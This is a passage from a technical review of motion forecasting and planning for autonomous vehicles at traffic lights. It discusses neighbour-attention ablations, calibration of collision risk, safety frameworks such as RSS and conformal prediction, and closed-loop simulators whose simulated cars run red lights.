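Removing attention between vehicles increased the average error by 11 cm, about twice as much as removing the lights. On WOMD, where most of the lights were missing, interactions made nine times as much difference as the lights. The two experiments differ in other ways, and Kong and colleagues' evaluation may contain a mistake, but we would expect these results if poor light data explained much of the gap between the two effects on WOMD.

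In their ablation, Kong and colleagues compared their filter, which uses the light to choose neighbours, with a version that had no attention between vehicles at that stage. To show that the light is a good way to choose neighbours, they would also have needed to test a version in which every vehicle could attend to all the others.

The rule may also exclude vehicles that matter to the forecast. A driver turning left on a permissive green and the oncoming driver usually face different signal heads. If the model treats these as different signals, the filter removes the oncoming vehicle, which matters most to the turn. It would also remove a red-light runner from the forecasts for cross traffic. Some of this information may still reach the forecast through the decoder, which has its own attention between vehicles.

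Kong and colleagues acknowledge that V2X-RECT doesn't model future interactions, and they blame this for worse forecasts in dense traffic. In one example, a car meets a red light, and some of the predictions have it drive straight through. They attribute this to a shortage of such cases in the data.

### Do models rely on the wrong neighbours?

A model's prediction for a vehicle may also depend on neighbours that have nothing to do with that vehicle's behaviour. Attention makes this easy because the softmax never gives a neighbour zero weight. In the earlier example with a parked van, adding twenty more parked vehicles with the same score as the van would reduce the weight of the car ahead from 0.67 to 0.24 and give the parked vehicles a combined weight of 0.68. Training can lower their scores, but only if the data contain enough evidence that parked vehicles are irrelevant.

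*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this on WOMD. Five people watched a recording of each scene and marked every road user that affected how Waymo's own car drove. A road user counted as "causal" if even one person marked it, but only 13% met this standard. The researchers then deleted the rest from the models' input. The car's recorded path stayed the same, so a model that relied on the right evidence should have made nearly the same forecast.

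Deleting supposedly irrelevant vehicles hardly changed the average forecast error (minADE) of MultiPath++, which rose from 0.376 m to 0.395 m. But the error in individual scenes changed by an average of 0.141 m, or 38% of the original error. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall average because the forecasts improved in 43% of scenes. For the other models, the error in individual scenes changed by 25% to 35%. In one scene, the forecasts no longer included the correct right turn after the vehicles were deleted. A version of Scene Transformer that forecast vehicles jointly was more sensitive to the deletions than the marginal version, which forecast each vehicle separately (34% against 27%).

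When Roelofs and colleagues deleted equal numbers of causal and non-causal road users, deleting the causal ones changed the models' error nearly three times as much. They suggest that deleting non-causal road users still had an effect because the models may have memorized details such as distant parked cars, their training data may have included few such empty streets, or they may use other vehicles instead of the map to infer the road's layout. Ettinger and colleagues' results without a map make the last explanation quite plausible.

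Randomly deleting stationary road users during training reduced one model's minADE from 0.90 m to 0.82 m and made it less sensitive. This could worsen predictions at traffic lights, where a stationary queue is some of the best evidence that an approaching car will stop.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that the labels miss indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues didn't expect labellers to follow chains of cause and effect, so if the autonomous vehicle was behind a queue of five cars, they needed to mark only the nearest one. Deleting the other four removes evidence about when the queue will move. Rahimi and colleagues also point out that several road users can matter together even if none matters alone.

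To measure influence without human labels, researchers simulated small crowds of pedestrians and reran each scene with one person missing. The models' errors in estimating influence were about a tenth as large for people who had none as for people who had some. The researchers concluded that models are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours, and that the larger problem is underestimating influence, especially when it passes through someone else. However, a model that ignored everybody would also make no error for people without influence, so the evidence for robustness is weak. The underestimation is more worrying for traffic lights, where influence routinely passes down a queue, though results from simulated pedestrians may not apply to cars.

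*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) studied the same question with newer models. It used Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs by adding them in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes. Suppose a forecast is off by 10 m without neighbours, by 4 m if the model knows about either of two queued cars, and by 3 m if it knows about both. Each car reduces the error by 6 m when added first and by 1 m when added second, so each gets credit for 3.5 m. An ordinary ablation that removed only one car would credit it with 1 m.

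Jost and colleagues then compared forecasts using all the neighbours, only those with a helpful Shapley value, and none. The table shows minADE.

| Model and data | All neighbours | Only helpful ones | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.203 m | 1.106 m | 1.317 m |
| MTR, WOMD | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| BeTop, joint forecasts on WOMD | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |

The researchers conclude that many neighbours make forecasts worse and nearly cancel out the benefit of the few that help. This fits the results for QEANet much better than those for MTR, whose forecasts improved a lot with neighbours included but barely improved further when the unhelpful ones were dropped. WOMD has about a hundred times as many hours of data as nuScenes, which may have helped MTR learn which neighbours to ignore. The researchers also needed to know the true future to identify the helpful neighbours,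 and keeping only those would improve the score even if each neighbour's effect were pure chance.

Using Roelofs and colleagues' labels, Jost and colleagues found that deleting causal road users changed MTR's error by 62% on average, compared with 13% for non-causal ones. The 13% figure is about half the lowest figure in the 2022 tests, so newer models may have become less sensitive to irrelevant traffic.

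The most troubling result comes from training QEANet five times on the same data with different random starting points. Which neighbours were helpful varied among the five copies almost as much as it would by chance. A developer who checks that one copy reacts to the right vehicles at a junction would therefore have to check again after every retraining.

Researchers have tried to make models more selective about which vehicles affect their forecasts. *Curb Your Attention* (2024) trains an extra network to estimate which vehicles influence which, and adds noise to the information from the rest. Jost and colleagues instead penalize the amount of information that a model uses from neighbouring vehicles. This reduced MTR's sensitivity to non-causal road users only from 12.7% to 11.6%, and BeTop's joint forecasts became slightly less accurate. Retrained copies of MTR also still differed in which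 neighbours mattered to their forecasts.

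## How a forecast becomes a decision to brake, wait or turn

An autonomous vehicle has to choose one action even when the forecast gives several possible futures for the same car. In the left-turn example, it has to choose between turning and waiting before it knows whether the oncoming car will stop for the yellow light.

### From predicted paths to one action

A typical planner generates several possible plans for its own vehicle, such as turning now, creeping forward or staying where it is. Each plan is a list of positions at successive times, like a trajectory forecast. The planner compares each plan with the predicted paths of other road users and checks whether any outlines, enlarged by a safety margin, would overlap at the same moment. Two paths can cross safely if the vehicles reach the crossing at different times. The planner then gives each plan a penalty score, usually based on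 collision risk, lost time and harsh braking or steering, and picks the plan with the lowest score.

The vehicle carries out only the beginning of the chosen plan. In the simulations in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025), it follows each plan for a tenth of a second and then makes a new one.

Engineers use two measures of how close two vehicles come to colliding. Time to collision (TTC) is how long they would take to collide if both kept their current speed and direction. Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict point and the other arriving there. A planner can calculate TTC at any moment and predict PET for any pair of paths, but PET is known for certain only once the second vehicle has reached the conflict point.

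In the left-turn example, the planner predicts a collision if the oncoming car holds its speed, because the car arrives 3.7 s after the yellow starts and the turning vehicle doesn't clear its path until 4 s. If the turn had started a second earlier, the vehicles would miss each other by 0.7 s (the PET), which most passengers would find alarming.

### How sure the vehicle must be

Let $p$ be the probability that the oncoming car goes, $C$ the cost of a crash and $W$ the cost of waiting. If a crash follows whenever the car goes, turning has the lower expected cost only when

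$$pC < W, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{W}{C}.$$

Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as waiting. Turning is then justified only if the chance that the oncoming car will not stop is below 1 in 10,000. Based on McGee and colleagues' data, that chance is about 82% when the light turns yellow, so the expected harm of turning is 8,200 times that of waiting. Even if the predicted chance of the car stopping were 99%, the expected harm of turning would still be 100 times that of waiting.

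The vehicle should wait and turn once the oncoming car has either passed or almost stopped, because waiting still leaves enough time to turn. The oncoming car clears the conflict point 4.0 s after the yellow starts. With a 3.5 s yellow and about 1.7 s of clearance time, cross traffic gets green at 5.2 s, and its first queued car typically needs another four seconds to reach a conflict point. That gives the waiting vehicle about five seconds to finish a two-second turn, provided that no second oncoming car comes through late and no cross-traffic car arrives at speed just as its light changes.

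The ratio of 10,000 is a judgement, and a different ratio would give a different threshold. The threshold would also be higher if oncoming drivers usually braked for a turning vehicle. If nine in ten avoided the crash this way, it would rise to 1 in 1,000. But any reasonable threshold is far below the probabilities that forecasting research usually examines.

Suppose a model gives a car a 1 in 10,000 chance of not stopping. To check that figure with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 30,000 comparable cases, and the car would have to stop in every one. That is six times as many cars as McGee and colleagues placed in the indecision zone. A model that predicts by drawing samples would also probably miss an outcome this rare, because 128 samples have only about a 1.3% chance of including it.

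Displacement errors don't help much in checking the small probabilities that decide whether a vehicle turns. minADE ignores probabilities altogether. Baniodeh and colleagues also use a version of ADE that weights each trajectory's error by its probability. But if the other car stops, this measure would differ by only a few centimetres between a model that gave "goes" a probability of 1% and one that predicted the same trajectories but gave it 1 in 100,000. If an autonomous vehicle turns only when that probability is below 1 in 10,000, it would wait when using the first model and turn when using the second.

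### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A forecast is calibrated if events that it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) compared each mode's probability with how often that mode was the closest to the path the vehicle took, and the two matched well. But probabilities that match well overall can still have large relative errors near zero.

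In *CoSel* (2026), the probabilities that the model assigned to modes were off by only about one percentage point on average, but its estimates of collision risk were less accurate. The researchers laid 15 constant-speed paths over each scene from two simulated towns and checked which paths hit another road user. Of the paths that the model had rated as having no risk, 7.1% led to a collision. This fell to 2.9% when the model also received detections from roadside sensors, so part of the missed risk probably came from road users that the vehicle's own sensors didn't detect. The model overestimated risks in the middle of the range, where a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to an actual risk of 24%.

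The 7.1% isn't a crash rate, because the test paths never slowed down and the other road users couldn't react. It is still 700 times the threshold in the left-turn example.

The problem may be worst at junctions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review, concludes that models often underestimate uncertainty in unfamiliar or interactive scenes, and that researchers have paid much less attention to calibration than to estimating uncertainty. In *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), prediction errors fell into a low group and a high group, so an average error describes neither. The high group made up between 5.9% and 42.3% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

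Since planners can't rely on small probabilities being right, engineers add safeguards that depend on them less.

### Plans that suit several futures

A contingency planner prepares a plan for each predicted future but makes all the plans identical for the first moments, which gives the vehicle time to detect which future is happening. In the left-turn example, the vehicle could creep towards the conflict point, then either complete the turn or stop short. At 3 m/s, it can stop in 1.5 m with gentle braking. Two seconds after the light turns yellow, an oncoming driver who is going to stop will typically have slowed from 15 m/s to about 11 m/s, which sensors can easily detect.

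In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues paired several forecasting models with two planners. One used only the most probable future of each road user, and the other made contingency plans. They drove a simulated car through 50 recorded scenes in which road users had to interact to avoid reaching a conflict point at about the same time. They scored the driving from 0 to 1, combining safety, progress and comfort.

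| Forecasts | Collisions, single future | Collisions, contingency plans | Score, single future | Score, contingency plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (the recorded future) | 12% | 2% | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| MTR | 12% | 8% | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, 86% fewer parameters | 16% | 2% | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 14% | 6% | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Simple motion rules | 18% | 4% | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Contingency planning reduced collisions with every forecast, but the car drove more slowly, averaging 7.9 to 8.6 m/s instead of 8.9 to 9.6 m/s, and its ride was slightly jerkier. Each collision counts for 2 percentage points, so most differences within a column amount to only one or two scenes.

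Most surprisingly, the planner in the top row had a perfect forecast of what everyone else would do and still crashed in six of 50 scenes. The contingency planner did better there, which can't be because it covers several futures, since a perfect forecast contains only one. The planners also differ in how they search for a safe path, and that probably accounts for some of the benefit in the other rows.

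A contingency plan covers only the futures in the forecast. *CogDrive* (2025) plans a short emergency trajectory that is safe in every predicted mode, but if the oncoming car stops in all of them, the trajectory won't protect against the car continuing.

### Worst cases and reasonable worst cases

Another approach uses a reachable set, which contains every position a vehicle could get to within assumed limits on acceleration and braking, regardless of how probable each position is. Say the oncoming car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brake at 8 m/s². After one second, its front could be anywhere in a 5.5 m stretch of road, and after three seconds, anywhere in 44 m. The set includes the conflict point from 2.9 s onward, so a turn that ends at 4 s isn't allowed.

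The turn would be allowed only if the oncoming car started at least 84 m from the conflict point, a gap of 5.6 s at its current speed. That isn't excessive, because only about half of the drivers in Ragland and colleagues' study accepted a gap of 6 s. The caution becomes a problem when the vehicle must plan further ahead. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that the sets grow with the horizon, so the planner rejects and revises more of its plans. The paper's planner always keeps a verified plan for reaching a safe state, and uses it if it can't find a new one that passes the check.

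*Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes how engineers compute the set of places a car could reach, then remove those it could reach only by breaking traffic rules. If the oncoming light is red, the set ends at the stop line and the autonomous vehicle can turn. Without this step, the autonomous vehicle could hardly ever use a green arrow while a car was approaching, but the step also means that the safety guarantee no longer covers drivers who run the light.

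Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a compromise in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), aims for a vehicle that never causes a crash, since no vehicle can avoid being hit in every situation. It assumes that others behave no worse than a set of reasonable limits. For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

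$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{min}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max}}}\right]_+ ,$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ before responding and then brakes by at least $a_{\text{min}}$, while the front car brakes by at most $a_{\text{max}}$. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

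In one example, both cars are travelling at 15 m/s. The rear car takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. If the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s², the safe distance is 26 m. If the front car could stop instantly, it would be 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that stricter assumptions cover more real behaviour but produce extremely defensive driving. They want regulators to set the limits.

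At traffic lights, RSS gives the route with a green light priority over the route with a red light. A driver with green must still brake for a car stuck in the junction, if there is room, because "right of way is given, not taken". A vehicle making a permissive left turn has no priority over oncoming traffic. Roughly, it may block the conflict point only if the oncoming car could still stop before reaching it. With a human response time of 1 s and the same limits, the oncoming car needs 52 m to stop. It is 25 m from the conflict point when the turning vehicle arrives there, so RSS forbids the turn too. RSS does not use a forecast of what the driver will probably do.

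*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the earlier proofs by deriving conditions for intersections automatically. It reports that the condition it tested was safe and not overly conservative. Such a proof applies only while the assumed limits hold, so a driver who brakes harder or reacts later than assumed can still cause a crash.

A planner can also explicitly accept some risk. *RADIUS* (2023) simulated 100 left turns across two oncoming lanes with different limits on collision risk. Higher limits produced quicker turns, but the limits went up to 50%, so the experiment shows little about the range that would matter on a road.

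### Regions with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction takes any forecasting model and adds a region around its forecast that should contain the true position with a chosen probability. Engineers run the model on $n$ recorded cases that it wasn't trained on and sort its errors from smallest to largest. If they accept a miss rate of $\alpha$, the radius of the region is the error in position

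$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

of the sorted list. With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, it is the 90th smallest error. As *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) explains, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. It does require new cases to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of situations.

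For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the method needs at least 9,999 recorded cases. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the region is infinite. The regions are large even at miss rates far too high for a left turn. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025), the average region at intersections grew from 303 to 1,312 square metres as the miss rate fell from 20% to 5%. The larger region has the area of a circle 41 m across, about twice the width of the junction in the example. A planner that had to avoid all of it would probably never turn in traffic.

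Guarantees for individual moments also weaken when a planner combines them over a whole trajectory. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the risk over a trajectory is at most the sum of the risks at each step. A four-second plan checked ten times a second has 40 steps, so a miss rate of 0.1% per step guarantees only that the total is at most 4%.

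*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds on average across trajectories, not for a particular scene. This is the most serious limitation for traffic lights. If 2% of the recorded cases involve a yellow light, a predicted region with 95% coverage could miss the car's actual path in all of them and still meet its guarantee. Engineers could calibrate separately for cars approaching a yellow light, but they would then need thousands of recordings of that situation alone.

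A planner picks the path that looks safest, so it tends to pick paths for which the forecast was too optimistic. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) addresses this by calibrating the clearance of the path the planner chose. It also treats a whole drive as one case, because moments from the same drive resemble each other.

### Emergency braking and the price of caution

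The last safeguard is an emergency brake that works independently of the planner. In its simplest form, it measures the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead and brakes when the time to collision falls below a limit. This calculation doesn't depend on why the object is there or what its driver intends, so a wrong forecast can't disable the brake.

Time to collision (TTC) is a simple measure, which also limits its usefulness. A low TTC limit for braking leaves the vehicle too little time to stop, while a high one makes it brake for cars that were about to turn off or stop anyway. Recalls of automated vehicles have followed both late and unnecessary braking. Timing matters even more in a left turn. A vehicle approaching the conflict point at 5 m/s can make an emergency stop in about 1.6 m, but if it brakes after entering, it stops in the oncoming car's path.

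Caution doesn't guarantee safety either. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested an autonomous vehicle on left turns across oncoming traffic. In 221 of the 266 runs without a collision, the post-encroachment time (PET) was at least 5 s, which the paper classes as ultra-conservative. Seven other runs ended in collisions. Every collision-free run that began with a time to collision (TTC) above 1.64 s had a PET of at least 4.2 s, and all the close passes came from runs that began with a lower TTC. So the vehicle waited far longer than necessary when it had time, but its failures may have come from situations that left it very little, where a larger margin in ordinary cases wouldn't have helped.

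### When other drivers react

An oncoming driver may slow down because the autonomous vehicle has started to turn, so the forecast and the plan depend on each other. The planning described so far leaves this out by treating the forecast as fixed. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes models that treat the interaction as a game, in which one driver turns or waits and the other keeps driving or slows down.

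A vehicle that doesn't account for how other drivers react to it may wait for a gap that never comes. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) compared planners on simulated left turns through dense oncoming traffic. Its proposed planner made small moves to test whether an oncoming driver would cooperate. In 20 runs, it had no collisions and got stuck once, while one of the other planners often deadlocked and another waited unnecessarily. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of 10%.

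Predicting reactions from recordings has a trap of its own. In the previous section's example, a human driver turned in 5% of cases if the oncoming car kept going and in 90% if it stopped. The oncoming car stopped 18% of the time. Among the cases in which the driver turned, the oncoming car therefore stopped in

$$\frac{0.18 \times 0.90}{0.18 \times 0.90 + 0.82 \times 0.05} \approx 80\%.$$

A model trained on these recordings could learn that oncoming cars usually stop when someone turns. But in this example, drivers turned because they saw the oncoming car stopping, and their turns had no effect on it. A planner that used the model to predict the result of turning now would get an 80% chance that the oncoming car would stop, when the real chance was still 18%.

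Recordings can't easily separate these two explanations, and both occur in real traffic. Some of the through drivers who yielded in Chen and colleagues' recordings presumably reacted to the turning vehicle. A cautious planner could assume that no driver will yield until that driver visibly slows down, but in dense traffic the vehicle would then wait endlessly again.

### Whether more accurate forecasts give better driving

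Tests on recordings leave out this feedback, so a model's leaderboard rank may be only weakly related to how well a vehicle drives with it. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* They measured the errors of eight forecasting methods on recorded simulator traffic, then had a simulated vehicle drive with each. The driving score combined speed, smoothness and how rarely the vehicle came within 1 m of others.

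Average displacement error on the recordings had no significant relationship with the driving score. With the more sophisticated of two planners, methods with larger errors seemed to drive better, though this could be chance. When Tran and colleagues instead measured the errors while the vehicle was driving, lower errors went with better scores. They attribute 77% of the mismatch with one planner and 70% with the other to what they call the dynamics gap. Each method makes the vehicle drive differently, so others respond differently and the method faces different situations. These percentages aren't separate shares of a whole, since by the same calculation, allowing for several predicted futures also accounts for 70% with the simpler planner.

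Computing speed also mattered, because a late forecast uses up time that the planner needs. When the simulation ran in real time, constant velocity, which takes a millisecond to compute, performed best. When the researchers slowed the simulation to a thirtieth of real time, an LSTM did better.

Bouzidi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with newer models. MTR-Mini had slightly larger errors than MTR on most recordings, but its driving score was as good or better. With the contingency planner, scores held up until the average error exceeded about 1.3 m. The single-future planner did no better with learned models than with simple motion rules, apparently because it discarded most of what the learned models predicted. It also performed worse when the future a model rated most likely kept changing, which made the car jerk. Tran and colleagues found that such changes had only a weak effect,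 so how much they matter probably depends on the planner. Perfect forecasts had the highest score with both planners, so accuracy matters, but a difference of a few centimetres in average error between models on a leaderboard may not.

In Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, which can distort results. *iPad* (2025) found that versions of its planner with better collision scores against replayed traffic tended to drive worse in a simulation where other road users reacted to the car.

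In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores for the paths that planners chose for their own vehicles, not for their forecasts of other vehicles. Across seven planners, distance from the human driver's path was only weakly related to closed-loop driving (a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). A combined score for safety and progress correlated much more strongly, at 0.90 across eight planners. Progress alone reached 0.83 and avoiding collisions only 0.45. The collision figure was low partly because the closed-loop benchmark penalizes slow driving, so the planner with the best collision score ranked only fifth. Nearly all the planners also avoided about 98% or more of collisions, which left little variation in that score to correlate with closed-loop results.

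Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that as their models got better at forecasting, they also drove better. They trained one design in many sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving. With more training compute, both the forecast errors and the number of failed simulated drives fell steadily. They suggest that earlier studies found no link because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once, such as design, size and training objective.

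This explanation is convincing, and the results don't really conflict. Making the same model better at everything improves its driving, but a lower error doesn't show which of two different models will drive better. Waymo's test also counted it as a failure when the car got much further or less far than the human driver had, so the result doesn't measure only collisions. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding or removing the colour of the light. The 2 cm improvement from including it in Ettinger and colleagues' ablation could therefore make no difference to a planner, or it could come from a few cars whose stops the planner badly needed to predict.

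### What current systems forecast

Baniodeh and colleagues' model merges forecasting and planning. During its main training, it jointly predicts the movements of eight road users, including the autonomous vehicle, over 11 seconds. Its inputs include the recent states of the traffic lights and how confident the perception system is in each. In a short second stage of training, it receives a route and outputs a plan for the autonomous vehicle only. It then no longer forecasts the oncoming car's movements for a separate planner to check, although what it learned about other drivers may still shape the plan. The paper is a study of scaling, so Waymo's taxis may work differently.

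End-to-end systems turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Waymo describes a deliberately simple one, built on Google's Gemini Flash, as a baseline for other researchers. It receives one image from each of eight cameras, three seconds of the car's own motion and a rough route. Without earlier images, it can't measure how fast an oncoming car is moving, so it would have to judge from cues such as that car's position or a dipping bonnet. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), a survey, describes Rivian's and NVIDIA's systems as mapping sensor data to a trajectory or to steering. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the companies also compute explicit forecasts as a safety check.

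A driving model that doesn't output a forecast may still represent one internally. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read other vehicles' future positions from the internal activations of driving models. A model that had learned by imitating recorded drivers and one that had learned by trial and error in simulation both contained some information about where nearby vehicles would go. Before collisions, however, the other vehicle stood out clearly in the activations only in the last second. That is too late to stop a car travelling at 15 m/s, which would still be moving at 7 m/s after braking at 8 m/s² for one second.

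Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal forecasts, either correcting a mistake or making another vehicle appear to be on a collision course. The model's own plan, also read by a probe, changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating model and 37 of 58 for the other, so the internal forecasts often influence the plan. The probes divided the surroundings into squares 12.5 m wide, too coarse to show whether a car would stop at its line or a few metres past it. None of the scenes given to either model contained a traffic light, because the simulator couldn't handle them.

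## Simulations in which predicted vehicles react to one another

In an open-loop test, every forecast starts from positions that real cars reached. A closed-loop traffic simulation uses a recording or a conventional simulator only for the first second or two. After that, the model moves every car a short step, takes the resulting scene as its next input, and moves them all again. Developers use these simulations to test autonomous vehicles in traffic that reacts to them. The simulations can also expose faults in a model that are not apparent from its displacement errors.

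### How small errors grow

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 3 m/s² to stop at a red light 37.5 m ahead, but a model simulates it braking 5% too gently, at 2.85 m/s². After two seconds, the simulated car is only 0.3 m too far forward and its average error so far is 0.1 m, which would be an excellent score, but it eventually stops 2 m past the stop line.

Most cars beyond a stop line in the training data were driving through the junction, so the model may accelerate this one too. Drivers on the cross street then have to react to a car that shouldn't be there. That situation is also rare in recordings, so the model's predictions for those drivers get worse as well, in a process researchers call compounding error.

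*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) measured how forecast frequency affects error in simulation, using Wayformer, the forecasting model that Wu and colleagues also tested. When Wayformer made a new forecast every half second, its average error over eight seconds was 2.5 m. When it made one every tenth of a second, the error rose to 6.8 m, not much better than the 7.9 m from assuming constant velocity. Frequent forecasts help on a real road because each one uses fresh sensor data, but in the simulation the only new data were the model's own outputs.

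Some models produce far fewer collisions than others. In *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, Liang (2025) ran 60 s simulations. TrafficBots, a learned simulator, had a collision rate of 25%. SMART, also learned, had a rate of 0.35%, slightly below the 0.47% of SUMO, which uses hand-written driving rules. But SMART's cars left the road almost three times as often as SUMO's. At one signalized intersection, about 50 s into the run, SMART's left-turning cars failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collided.

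### IntTrajSim and the red lights

Ranjan and colleagues' IntTrajSim had trouble with something more basic, stopping at red lights. To train it, they recreated an intersection in Gainesville, Florida, in SUMO and generated six hours of traffic. For each car, the model receives the car's recent motion, up to two vehicles ahead in its lane, the next stretches of lane, the position of the stop line and the current colour of its light, but not the time left before the light changes.

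In the test, SUMO controlled the lights, added new cars, and drove each car for its first two seconds before the model took over. Of the 1,026 cars the model drove, 169 (16.5%) ran a red light. None of SUMO's own cars did, so the model can't have learned this from examples in its training data.

*Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier models, trained on 36 hours of simulated traffic, at the same intersection. Both models received the light's colour, and one also received the car's position relative to the intersection. The table shows how many cars from each direction ran a red light.

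| Model | Eastbound (319 cars) | Northbound (359) | Westbound (348) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 109 | 25 | 22 | 156 |
| Earlier model with position | 0 | 0 | 152 | 152 |
| IntTrajSim | 1 | 0 | 168 | 169 |

The totals are similar, but the violations happened in different places. In IntTrajSim's simulations, cars almost always obeyed the lights on two approaches, but nearly half of those on the third, the westbound one, ignored them. The westbound approach can't be unusually difficult in itself, because the first model did fairly well there. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the part of IntTrajSim that generates the trajectories. All three models received the colour of the light as an input, yet their simulated cars often disobeyed it.

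Some of these violations might be legal on a real road. The experiments forbade right turns on red, and right turns account for 69 of IntTrajSim's 169 violations.

The companion evaluation defines most of the other traffic measures. For example, a car counts as stopped inside the intersection if it moves at 8 km/h or less there for at least two seconds. Adding position to the earlier model cut these stops from 47 to 1 but hardly changed the number of red-light violations. IntTrajSim then eliminated the earlier model's 197 failures to set off on green and reduced near-collisions from 604 to 378, but red-light violations rose slightly.

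Fewer stops inside the intersection aren't necessarily an improvement either. Ranjan and colleagues expected no stops there, because they believed no movements in their simulation conflicted. But SUMO's own cars stopped there 44 times, always while turning left from the westbound approach, probably to let oncoming cars pass. IntTrajSim's cars never stopped on that turn, which may mean they failed to yield.

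### Enactor and the car in front

*A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor called Enactor. It predicts each car's speed and heading for the next tenth of a second, and a simple calculation then gives the new position. Three changes address the earlier problems. The model describes positions by their distance and angle from the centre of the intersection, which suits curved paths. During training, its own outputs gradually replace the true recent scene, so it is trained to recover from its errors. It also receives the position of the rear bumper of the car in front.

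The researchers compared Enactor with IntTrajSim at the Gainesville intersection and at a version of it with fewer lanes. They trained both models separately for each site. The errors are for two-second forecasts.

| Site and model | Average error | Final error | Red-light violations | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site, IntTrajSim | 0.183 m | 0.462 m | 169 | 378 |
| First site, Enactor | 0.137 m | 0.279 m | 5 | 366 |
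| Second site, IntTrajSim | 0.122 m | 0.309 m | 278 | 794 |
| Second site, Enactor | 0.128 m | 0.269 m | 1 | 534 |

At the second site, IntTrajSim had a lower average error than Enactor but committed 278 red-light violations, while Enactor committed one. Enactor's final error was lower, but only by 4 cm, which does not reflect how differently the two models behave at a red light. IntTrajSim's average error was also a third lower at the second site than at the first, yet it ran far more red lights there.

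Without the bumper position, Enactor produced 199 violations at the first site, more than IntTrajSim, so training on its own outputs alone was not enough. Ranjan and colleagues observed that cars in this version started braking at the right time but often stopped too late, past the line or past the rear of the car in front. It is less obvious why the bumper position would help the first car at a red light, which has no car to stop behind. Perhaps the model treats the absence of a leader as a sign that the car must stop at the line. The paper reports one result per version, so some of the difference could also come from chance in training.

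In the version without the bumper position, about a fifth of the cars ran a red light, but a traffic engineer who checked only speeds and delays would have missed the problem. The average travel time was 27.2 s, close to SUMO's 28.2 s, and the distribution of speeds was closer to SUMO's than the full model's was.

Enactor still has far too many near-collisions, while SUMO had only 32 at the first site and 42 at the second. Enactor's cars were also slow to accelerate on green at the second site, so they spent more time inside the intersection. The red-light results come entirely from simulated traffic. Ranjan and colleagues also trained Enactor on an hour of video from a real intersection, where its final error at five seconds was 1.28 m, compared with 2.45 m for the best constant-velocity method. But they tested only single forecasts there, so nobody knows how many red lights that version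 would run in a closed loop.

None of the three papers includes a simulation with the light removed from the model's input. This closed-loop equivalent of the ablations described earlier would show how much of each model's compliance comes from responding to the light and how much from following other cars.

### Scoring realism by likelihood

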